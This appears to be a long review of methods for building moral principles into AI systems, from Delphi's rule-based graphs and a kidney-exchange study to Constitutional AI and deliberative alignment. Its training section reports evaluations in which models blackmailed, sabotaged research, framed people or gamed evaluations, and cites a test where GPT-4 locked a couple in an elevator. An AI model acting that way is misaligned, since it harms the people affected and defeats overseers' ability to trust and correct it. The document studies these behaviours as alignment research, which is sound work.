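- **Who does what to whom.** COMET inferred that the person shot the bear "to protect yourself", although the phrase says that the child was in danger. This counts towards protection anyway, so the rule can reach a sensible verdict from a false belief about the motive. Counts alone also cannot distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing a child to save a bear.
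- **How much is at stake.** The rule treats "more strongly" as a matter of how many terms appear. A bomb that kills a million people might produce no more terms for killing than one gunshot does.
- **Whether killing was necessary.** A parent who could have walked away with the child has a much weaker excuse, but nothing in the count depends on the alternatives.
- **What justifies an exception.** Gert would compare a world in which everyone knows that such killings are allowed with one in which everyone knows they are not. The program compares two totals instead.

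The rule also may not cover bears. Gert thinks rational people would endorse a system that governs how they treat other moral agents, and a bear is not one. Someone who wants a rule against killing animals would need to argue for it separately.

The team wrote several versions of the same rule, some for whole events and others for parts of events. In their diagram for the bear, one "do not kill" node is negative and another is neutral. Gert's text does not determine which version is right. The team also picked the salient terms by looking at events in their development data, which makes the constraint less independent. If developers adjust a principle's word list until the verdicts look right, the program's agreement with those verdicts is no longer much evidence for the principle or the verdicts, even if the principle has excellent support of its own.

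Logical formulas can record more structure than word counts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model reads a text, picks out moral dilemmas and writes each pair of competing duties as logical statements. A program called Z3 can then check whether the statements can all be true together. In the bear case, one statement might be that the parent protects the child and the other that the parent does not shoot. If we add the premise that only shooting will protect the child, the three statements cannot all be true. That premise states that shooting is necessary, which the word counts leave out. But the language model has to supply the premise, and Z3 cannot check whether it is true. The prompt also instructs the model to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, so the translation may introduce some contradictions that were not in the original case.

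### Giving a language model the rule in plain words

Current language models can process "do not kill" directly, without a word list. A model can take into account that a child was in danger, check whether there was another way out, and assess whether the rule covers animals. But the developer no longer controls how the model interprets the rule, and the interpretation may change from one case to the next.

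He and colleagues illustrate this with a test in which they asked GPT-4 to act as a robot operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. Later, when told that time had passed, it released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. The model applied the same law both times but weighed the harms of infection and confinement differently, and the law includes no rule for weighing them.

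Developers can add priority rules, but the number of possible conflicts grows quickly. A set of *n* values has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten values produce 45. The longest test constitution in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) has ten principles, twelve priority rules and four conditional or overriding rules. A shorter one has six principles and five priority rules, including one for honesty against helpfulness and one for harmlessness against helpfulness. If honesty and harmlessness both outrank helpfulness, no rule in that list settles a conflict between honesty and harmlessness. The sister faces this conflict when the truth would hurt her brother.

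In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by using language models to write more than 410,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave.

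All five models failed the check on 1.1% of a random sample of these requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed sharply. Zhang and colleagues infer that many of these failures come from the document itself, because five very different answers should include an acceptable one if one exists. They also found contradictory principles when they read individual cases. The inference is not conclusive, because models from the same company may share a fault. The requests were also designed to cause conflict, so the percentages do not show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

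The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence of ambiguity. Each pair of judges agreed on about 70% of answers, although all three had the full document. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the principles, but some of it may be ordinary error. One of the judges, o3, was also among the models under test.

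He et al. borrow two remedies for ambiguous rules from law. One is to revise a rule until different interpreters apply it in the same way, as government agencies do when they turn a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other is to give the model guidelines for interpreting rules, like the legal canons judges use. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both remedies made a panel of model interpreters significantly more consistent. This makes it easier to predict how a written principle will be applied, but the interpreters could all agree on a bad reading. A more precise rule may also fit unforeseen cases worse, which is one reason legislators sometimes choose vague wording on purpose.

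### How much researchers' own values still matter

Having to select principles and translate them for a machine seems to support the Delphi team's claim that working bottom-up leaves less room for researchers' own values. As Jiang and colleagues point out, researchers must use their own moral judgment even to decide which principles to consider.

Their argument is right about individual verdicts, since no researcher decided what Delphi should return for each of thousands of phrases about phone calls and funerals. But researchers did decide which kinds of answer people could give and how to process them. For example, the Delphi team scored "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer, which hides any difference between an act people praise and one they merely allow.

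A study of kidney allocation shows how such choices can enter even when researchers try to leave them to the public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people to name features of patients that an allocation policy should and should not consider. They let participants propose the features to reduce the researchers' influence, then sorted the answers into categories. Eight categories had more mentions in favour than against:

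| Category | Should count | Should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health linked to behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept only the top three, because support dropped sharply after the third. That is a reasonable cut-off, but it meant a patient's children would not count. The instructions had also given age as an example of a feature, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge probably increased its total. They then had to make the categories concrete, much as the Delphi team did with "do not kill". "Health linked to behaviour" became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and "general health" became having no other major illness or having skin cancer in remission. The 289 other people who chose between the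 resulting patients could not express a view about anything this process had left out.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues also found that the exact weights they calculated from people's answers made little difference beyond the order in which those weights ranked patients. Using the ranking greatly changed some patients' chances compared with not prioritising anyone. Other developers could test their own technical choices in the same way, by changing a label, a cut-off or a word list and counting how many verdicts change. This would show where the developers' values have the most influence.

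Jiang and colleagues say they use Gert's rules as a demonstration, not an endorsement, and that other rule sets could replace them. That is fair for a research prototype, but a company that deployed such a system would be choosing a rule set for its users, whether or not it endorsed the philosophy behind the rules. Users could at least read Gert's ten rules and object to them, which is much harder to do with a cut-off or a list of salient terms that only the developers have seen.

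## Adding principles through training

Developers can use a principle to change what a model learns in two ways. They can use it to choose extra cases for people to judge, as the Delphi team did, or they can write it down and have a model produce and grade training examples according to it. The second method is closer to how AI companies now train language models, and it is the only one of the two that can train a model to follow the principle where people's judgments conflict with it.

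### Corrective examples

For Delphi+, their revised model, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from Delphi's public demo that covered topics it had handled badly. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities, such as religion and nationality. The rest were more general and included trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good". At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 question-answer pairs, which added about 12% to the Norm Bank.

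The team then repeated the human-rights audit, which has 8,094 statements in each wording:

| Wording | Delphi's failures | Delphi+'s failures |
|---|---|---|
| "have the right" | 1.3%, about 105 | 0.7%, about 57 |
| "should have the right" | 0.2%, about 16 | 0.1%, about 8 |

The first row shows a clear improvement. The second is less certain because the published rates are rounded. Delphi could have failed on 13 to 20 of the "should" statements and Delphi+ on 5 to 12, so the drop may be as small as one statement.

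It is also unclear which of the new examples helped. Delphi had no failures on gender in the original audit, so the 13,000 gender queries could not have improved its score there. Its highest failure rate was for socio-economic status. The article compares Delphi+ only with Delphi, so it can't separate the effect of choosing these topics from the effect of adding data. A third model, trained on 200,000 extra judgments about randomly chosen topics, would separate the two. Annotators were also shown Delphi's answers, which may have led them to leave some mildly prejudiced ones uncorrected.

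Jiang and colleagues call the method "still data driven" and say only that it approximates a top-down measure. A concern for justice guided the choice of questions, but the annotators supplied every verdict, and no principle could reject one. The method's success therefore depends on why Delphi went wrong. Asking people about more cases fills the gap if the Norm Bank had too few of some kind, but it teaches Delphi the same prejudice again if most people share it.

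Delphi+ is therefore better described as bottom-up learning from a better-chosen sample, much like DePaul's advice to consider more cases. Failures fell from 105 to 57, which suggests that many of Delphi's errors were not convictions that annotators would defend when asked directly.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

Researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, a way to train a language model on written principles with much less human labelling. To illustrate the steps, suppose the sister from the birthday party asks a chatbot to write her brother a message saying that his dull speech was the best she has ever heard.

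1. **Draft.** The model writes the message as requested.
2. **Critique.** Developers give the model its own draft with a principle, such as "do not help to deceive people", and ask how the draft breaks it. The model points out that the sister did not enjoy the speech.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites the message to say that she was glad he spoke about their father. Developers then train the model to produce this revised answer directly from the request, without the draft or the critique.
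4. **Preference training.** The model writes two answers to each of many new requests and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, give the usual training loss, which for a single pair is

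loss = − log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*\*) − *r*(*x*, *y*))

Here *r* is the score, *x* is the request, *y*\* is the preferred answer and *y* is the other one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the honest message scores 2 and the flattering one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the honest message's score above the other. In ordinary training from human feedback, people choose the preferred answer. In Constitutional AI, a model chooses it by consulting a principle.

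Here the principle can override common opinion. The revision step removes the lie even if most contributors would praise the speech. But the model interprets the principle using what it learned from human writing. If it did not learn that giving less weight to a homeless person's claim is unfair, it will not flag this when applying a principle of fairness.

### Reasoning from a written specification

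Constitutional AI in its original form trains a model to give answers that fit the principles. Deliberative alignment, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024, also trains it to reason about the rules before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) summarises the procedure. Developers give a capable reasoning model a request *p* and the relevant policies *π*, and the model writes out its reasoning *c* and a response *r*. They then train a model, either the same one or another, to produce *c* and *r* from *p* alone:

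- generating the examples: (*p*, *π*) → (*c*, *r*)
- training on them: *p* → (*c*, *r*)

The training input leaves out the policies, so the model has to learn what they require. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), most methods of this kind aim to produce behaviour that once needed a safety prompt without using one. This also saves computation, because developers no longer have to include a long set of policies with every request.

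The reasoning step helps when several rules apply to one request. A model can work out that the sister's message would deceive her brother, that honesty might hurt him, and that she could say something both kind and true. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally follow specifications better than models that answer at once. But if nothing she could say is both kind and true, the model needs a way to decide which rule takes priority.

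*SpecAlign* (2026) ranks all 8 to 13 rules in each training specification, generally from strictest to least strict, and the earlier rule takes precedence in any conflict. This settles every conflict, whereas a list of priorities for particular pairs of rules can leave some unsettled. But the ranking stays the same however much is at stake. If honesty ranks above sparing people's feelings, the model has to treat the sister's white lie as firmly as a lie about a car's brakes.

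### What companies do now, and with what effect

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*.

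Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe part of this training and measure its effects. They tested models on fictional scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples:

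| Further training | Size, in tokens (short pieces of text) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example in that set showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the test, yet the rate fell by less than a third. Examples that also gave reasons worked far better. Those reasons appeared in the answer to the user, not in private reasoning, so the result does not show whether the model later reasons the same way before it acts.

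The last row is stronger evidence that the model learned something general, because in these examples a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI itself has to act. To make the examples, the team divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a scenario for each, improve it and answer it. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section. This final step is close to the critique and revision of 2022, and it accounted for most of the improvement. The rate of misconduct was 19% when the team left it out, but rose only to 2%, which is within the margin of error, when they left out the step that improved the scenarios.

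Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training examples with the preference model that Anthropic was using at the time, but this worked worse than simply checking that the AI had resisted temptation. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. If so, giving it better principles would not necessarily have helped, since it would still have had to recognise when an answer followed them.

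Another method teaches the principles through documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on machine-written documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AI systems behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They found that documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did. They suggest this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, while a model trained on chats about unfamiliar facts may learn that an assistant makes things up. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

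These are a company's measurements of its own models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides a partly independent test, though Roger also works at Anthropic. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. They included the last two, which have no moral importance, because the model did not already have those preferences, so any change would be easy to see.

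The researchers combined the methods above. They first trained the model on documents about the rules. They then trained it on answers it had written with the constitution in its input, but removed the constitution from the input for this training. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, with another model scoring how well each answer followed the rules.

The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They gamed the scoring less often on one set of written tasks and gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests. Their scores on science questions and instruction following stayed about the same, and they cheated on a coding test about as often as before. Lying fell after the first two stages but returned close to its original rate after the third. On a test of harmful actions similar to the one Kutasov and colleagues used, two of the three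 versions did somewhat worse than the untrained model. Further training that rewards breaking the rules can override much of what the models learned.

The three constitutions had the same rules but differed in the reasons they gave. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from the interests of the United States. The reasons made little difference to how the models behaved. This does not necessarily conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that explanations matter, because they varied whether the example answers contained explanations. Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons in the constitution, and in all three versions the model practised reasoning about the rules. Their third constitution also gave an odd reason for avoiding harm, that it helps people trust American AI. They cite another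 study in which explaining the values behind a set of rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. The evidence so far favours including reasons, but how much they help probably depends on the reasons and on the model.

### A proposal based on reflective equilibrium

Yi and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia, want to combine written principles with what a model learns from its users. They took the idea from the 2021 Delphi preprint and call their framework Equilibrium Alignment. From the top down, developers choose a list of high-priority values, *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, and train the model on *P*(*y* | *x*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ), the probability of an answer *y* given a request *x* and those values. From the bottom up, the model infers a further value from conversations and feedback:

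*v*′ = argmax over *v* of E[*P*_human(*v* | *x*, *y*)]

Here *x* is a request from a user, *y* is the model's answer, and *P*_human(*v* | *x*, *y*) can be read as the probability that people would say the answer expresses value *v*. E takes the average over many exchanges, and argmax picks the value with the highest average. Suppose users make three requests equally often, and people rate the answers as follows:

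| Exchange | Kindness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Praising a dull speech | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Praising a bad dinner | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Describing a car's worn brakes to a buyer | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The inferred value is kindness. Yi and colleagues hope that this part of the framework will help a model adjust to different cultures and situations, but averaging across situations obscures that honesty matters most when someone is selling a car. Inferring values separately for each kind of situation would avoid this, but someone would have to decide in advance which situations to separate.

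A more basic problem is that the formula averages over answers the model already gives to find which value people see in them, but ignores whether people approve. If a model constantly flatters its users, the inferred value could be flattery even if they resent it. Including users' approval would help, but the result would then also reflect any prejudice they share.

The listed values are supposed to keep such prejudices in check. To choose them, Yi and colleagues adapt Immanuel Kant's test of whether a principle could become a universal law. For a proposed principle *c*, they calculate

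*π*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*S*₁) × *P*(*S*₂)

where *S*₁ is a catastrophe for AI or society, *S*₂ is a violation of what most people want, and the sum covers different models and tasks. A principle passes if *π*(*c*) is close to zero. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a principle can pass when only one of them is small. A rule that AI must answer every question in rhyme might have a 90% chance of going against most people's wishes and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The product is 0.0009, so the rule could pass. Adding the probabilities would fix this. But the test would still defer to what most people want, so it offers little protection against errors that the majority shares.

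Yi and colleagues did not test Equilibrium Alignment. In their only experiment, they gave existing language models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, and they warn that it may have too few questions to support firm conclusions. They also do not explain how a model should combine *v*′ with the listed values, beyond giving the listed values high priority. The term "equilibrium" therefore describes an aim more than a procedure, and a programmer could not build the system without a rule for combining the values.

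Their plan for evaluating such a system is more useful. They would test moral judgment and moral action separately, because a model can give the expected verdict on a moral question and then violate the same value while writing or analysing something. Delphi's tests cover only judgment, while the blackmail scenarios test action.

### Comparing the methods

Delphi+ required people to check 78,131 queries at least three times each. Training on written principles replaces most of this work with computing. The amount of text ranges from 3 million tokens for Anthropic's advice examples to about 250 million, in nearly 180,000 documents, for the largest set in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). About a fifth of the text generated for that set was discarded, including documents that copied twelve words in a row from the rules. Generating examples also requires a capable model. Khursheed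 and colleagues used Claude models to write the documents and questions and to judge the answers, so their much smaller model learned Claude's interpretation of the rules. If developers also use Claude to check the trained model, a passing result is not independent evidence that the model follows the rules correctly.

**Unforeseen cases.** Corrective examples help most with cases that resemble them, and some training on principles has the same limit. After training on scenarios like the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The examples of advice improved behaviour in a wider range of situations. A written principle can cover a case that nobody anticipated, but a model may still fail to apply it, as the mixed results from gpt-oss-20b show.

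Nobody can say which of the 200,000 new pairs changed a particular Delphi+ verdict. Training on principles leaves better records, since developers can keep each draft, the principle applied to it and the revision. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) turns each principle into a rule with four parts: a label for the principle, its level of authority, the condition under which it applies, and what the model must then do. If the training records included these labels, a developer could look up every example that depends on a given rule.

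The records show where the training data came from, but not why the finished model gave a particular answer, and the model's own explanation is not a reliable guide. Two of Khursheed and colleagues' models made almost the same choices, but when asked to explain them, one cited its constitution and the other cited benefits to America, as each had learned to do. Training can therefore change a model's explanations while leaving its behaviour much the same.

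To correct Delphi+ after training, developers have to find more cases that it gets wrong, pay people to judge them and rely on the majority being right. With written principles, they can change a sentence, replace the examples that relied on the old version and train again. Checking the principles for contradictions before training takes much less work than discovering them in a trained model. In practice, as Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, correction mostly goes from principles to answers. With either method, a developer who finds a bad verdict must retrain the model to change it, then check that the retraining has not changed other verdicts.

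## Applying principles when the model decides

Developers can apply principles to a model's verdicts each time it answers a query, without retraining the model. If a principle turns out to be wrong, they can edit it and the change takes effect at once. The program needs a way to settle conflicts between the principles and the model's verdicts. It can add up weights, as Delphi-Hybrid does, so that enough minor considerations outweigh a major one. Or it can rank principles strictly, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones leave the question open.

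### From a phrase to a graph of verdicts

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the program with "shooting a bear to save your child". It works in six steps:

1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters discard any that differ too much in length or change who does what to whom. A paraphrase must also imply the original phrase and follow from it.
2. The program splits the phrase into a main event, "shooting a bear", and a secondary one, "save your child". It looks for words that join the two, such as "because", "if" and "by".
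3. Delphi judges the original phrase, the paraphrases and the parts. Symbolic rules based on Gert's list add verdicts of their own. Each verdict is positive, neutral or negative.
4. The program makes each verdict a node in a graph and draws an edge between any two that conflict.
5. It solves a MAX-SAT problem to decide which verdicts to drop.
6. The remaining verdicts vote, and the majority determines the answer.

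Two verdicts conflict if they break any of three logical constraints. Verdicts that apply the same moral concept should agree, so two versions of "do not kill" conflict if one returns "negative" and the other "neutral", as happens with the bear. A verdict should also be consistent with what it entails under other concepts, and no verdict should directly contradict another.

Jiang and colleagues call the result a moral constraint graph. A developer who doesn't need a single answer can stop at the fourth step and show people the graph. This would suit questions on which people reasonably disagree.

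### Choosing which verdicts to drop

A MAX-SAT problem asks for the choice that satisfies as many constraints as possible, by number or weight, when they cannot all hold together. Here, *x*ᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it. For each conflict between verdicts *i* and *j*, *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the program drops at least one of them. The program looks for the choice with the highest

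score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ, where *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ

The inequality forces *x*ᵢⱼ to 0 when the program keeps both verdicts. The score is therefore the total weight of the verdicts the program keeps plus one point for each conflict it removes. Delphi's verdicts on the original phrase and its paraphrases each have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from rules each have a weight of 1.

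Consider an invented set of verdicts on "performing genocide if it creates jobs":

| What the verdict is about | Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original phrase | Delphi | Positive | 3 |
| "Committing genocide in order to create jobs" | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| "Performing genocide" | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| "Creating jobs" | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| "Do not kill", applied to the whole phrase | Rule | Negative | 1 |
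| "Do not kill", applied to the main event | Rule | Negative | 1 |

Suppose the positive verdict on the original phrase conflicts with each of the four negative ones. The verdict on creating jobs conflicts with nothing, since creating jobs can be good even if genocide is wrong. Keeping all six verdicts scores 10. Dropping the verdict on the original phrase loses 3 points of weight but gains 1 point for each of the four conflicts it removes, for a score of 7 + 4 = 11. No other choice scores more than 10, so the program drops that verdict. Four of the five remaining verdicts are negative, so the program judges the act wrong by majority.

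The optimisation doesn't change the answer here, because counting all six verdicts would have given the same result, four to two. The vote also counts the verdict on "creating jobs" as a verdict on genocide, although the two are separate questions. A program could avoid this by counting only verdicts on the whole phrase and its main event.

### How far the rules can overrule Delphi

Dropping a verdict costs its weight and gains a point for each conflict with a verdict that the program keeps. A verdict with a weight of 3 is therefore safe until it conflicts with at least four others, or with three if the program breaks a tie against it. We can see the effect by removing one of the two "do not kill" verdicts from the example. Five choices now tie for the best score:

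| Verdicts dropped | Weight kept | Conflicts removed | Score | Vote, negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3–2 |
| The original phrase | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3–1 |
| "Performing genocide" | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2–2 |
| "Do not kill" | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2–2 |
| "Performing genocide" and "do not kill" | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1–2 |

The last choice would approve of the genocide. Jiang and colleagues describe the procedure as deterministic, so it should return the same answer every time, but the objective contains no moral reason to prefer any of these five choices over the others. Lowering the weight of Delphi's verdicts on whole phrases from 3 to 2.5 would break the tie and make dropping the mistaken verdict the single best choice.

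Delphi is harder to overrule with rules when it makes the same mistake on a paraphrase. Suppose the original six verdicts are changed so that Delphi also approves of the paraphrase, and both of these positive verdicts conflict with all three negative ones. Dropping the two mistaken verdicts scores 4 + 6 = 10, while dropping the three correct ones scores 7 + 6 = 13. The program therefore drops the three correct verdicts, and the remaining verdicts unanimously approve of genocide. Without the optimisation, the vote would have been tied three to three. To overrule Delphi here, the developers would need six negative verdicts from rules instead of two.

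In the team's diagram for "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi returns "neutral" for the phrase, but the rules produce six negative verdicts, two each for killing, impartiality and the general moral tone of the words, and the final answer is negative. Those six verdicts come from only three principles, because the developers wrote two versions of each. Writing a third version of "do not kill" would give that principle more influence, even if nobody had decided that killing was more serious than before.

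The team chose the weights of 3, 1 and 1 because they worked well on development data. This is a sensible way to improve predictions, but it makes a principle's influence depend on how much it helps the program match annotators' answers. If a principle corrected a prejudice that most annotators shared, the same procedure would tend to give that principle less weight.

*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) also uses MAX-SAT to make a model's answers consistent, but it sets the penalty for breaking each rule to the model's confidence in that rule. It then labels each statement true or false so as to minimise the total penalty. Similar weighting could help Delphi-Hybrid if Delphi were barely more likely to approve of the original phrase than to reject it, and much surer that the paraphrase was wrong. But a model trained on labels that nearly all express the same prejudice will be confident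 in that prejudice, and confidence weights would then help preserve it.

The optimisation takes little time. In *Language Models with Rationality*, it took less than a millisecond per question, while building a graph of about 600 statements would take about ten seconds even with as many steps as possible running in parallel. Delphi-Hybrid's graphs are much smaller, but it still has to run three different models to judge a short phrase.

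### What the hybrid version gains

To test Delphi-Hybrid, Jiang and colleagues collected queries from Delphi's public demo on strongly charged moral topics that were difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The team reports results separately for queries on which all five agreed and queries on which they disagreed. This is useful because a wrong answer to a unanimous query is more likely to be absurd, while a wrong answer after a three-to-two vote may just be the view of a reasonable minority.

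Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these adversarial queries and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid gets more queries right overall only when more than about 35% are adversarial, and few systems will face that many. But approving of genocide is a worse mistake than misjudging an unanswered phone call. If 5% of queries are adversarial, the hybrid is the better choice when errors on them matter more than about ten times as much as errors on the rest.

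The improvement may also overstate what the principles contribute. Because the test consists of queries that were hard for Delphi, another system of similar ability could do better on it just by making different mistakes. Delphi-Hybrid also differs from Delphi in several ways, and asking about paraphrases would probably correct some errors without any rules. Running the program with the rules switched off would separate the effect of the rules from that of the paraphrases.

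The test also does not show whether the rules correct shared prejudices, which was the main reason for adding principles. It measures agreement with a majority, and the article reports the human-rights audit only for Delphi and Delphi+. The clearer benefit is still that developers can trace and correct bad answers.

### Consistency without principles

A program can also make a model's verdicts more consistent without giving it any principles. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using samples from the Norm Bank and other moral tests. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions. The search begins with a few random labels, proposes changes one at a time, and keeps those that raise the score.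 It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

The method was given no labels to learn from, but with each of four openly available models it agreed with at least 81% of the human labels on 2,024 Norm Bank items. On the human-rights audit, it failed on 4.1% of statements, compared with 9.85% for the ordinary chatbot versions of the models, 11.97% for the versions without chatbot training, and 1.3% for Delphi.

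These results suggest that some of a model's errors conflict with other things it has learned, so making its verdicts consistent removes those errors. The human-rights result is weaker evidence, because the right answer to nearly every statement in the audit is to agree. The method looks for labels that predict one another, so it tends to give similar statements the same label. If a model already accepts most of the statements, the method pushes the rest towards the right answer, whether or not the model understands equal rights. The same method would reinforce a prejudice that ran consistently through the model's verdicts, because the unprejudiced labels would not fit the rest.

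Logic can also show that two duties conflict without showing which should take priority. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the Z3 program accepts a dilemma only if a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both. Of 185 candidates that a language model took from four classic books, 156 passed. The researchers then posed each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, including utilitarianism and care ethics. A utilitarian and a care ethicist may choose different duties in the same dilemma, and both choices are compatible with Z3's check.

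### Strict priority in a kidney exchange

In their kidney study, Freedman and colleagues settle conflicts by strict priority. A kidney exchange serves patients whose donors are willing but medically incompatible with them. Two patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient, and three or more can sometimes trade in a ring. A program must choose a set of swaps in which no donor gives more than one kidney.

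Often several sets of swaps would save the same number of people. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one of the two patients with type B has to wait. The standard program breaks this tie without any moral criterion, so the result depends on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's moral judgments to make this choice.

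Their three patient features, with two values each, gave eight possible profiles. Each of the 289 participants compared all 28 pairs of profiles and chose who should receive a single kidney, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers summarised these with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile *i* a score *p*ᵢ so that the probability of people choosing *i* over *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

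| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

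According to these scores, for example, about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, since 1/(1 + 0.236) is 0.81.

Treating the scores as the value of saving each patient would be a serious mistake. The last seven scores add up to only 0.48, so a program that maximised the total score would save one patient of the first type over seven others, one of each remaining type. Participants did not express that view. A high score means that people reliably choose a patient, which they may do even if they think that patient's claim is only slightly stronger.

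Freedman and colleagues avoid this by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients, *Q*, that any set of swaps can save. It then solves the problem again, considering only sets that save at least *Q* patients, and picks the one with the highest total score. It always chooses a ring that saves three people over a swap that saves two, whatever the patients' profiles. The researchers chose this rule because they had never asked participants to compare different numbers of patients. The rule is therefore a top-down principle, though few people would reject it.

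They tested the new program in 20 simulations of a kidney exchange, each covering five years. The standard program and the new one both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard program matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. The difference mainly affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, changed the results very little.

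So although the public's judgments were used only to break ties, they strongly affected some patients' chances because ties were common. If the first criterion had been the total number of years of life saved, calculated to the day, two sets of swaps would almost never have tied and the survey would have made almost no difference. When criteria are strictly ranked, the precision of the first determines how much influence the others have.

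A strict ranking would also stop several mistaken verdicts from outweighing a rule in Delphi-Hybrid. If "do not kill" always came first, the program would classify genocide as wrong however many of Delphi's verdicts favoured it. But it would also give that verdict on killing a bear to save a child. Strict priority therefore suits principles with few or no justified exceptions, such as a ban on genocide. Developers could make a few such principles absolute and leave the others to the weighted sum, provided the program can detect when the absolute ones apply.

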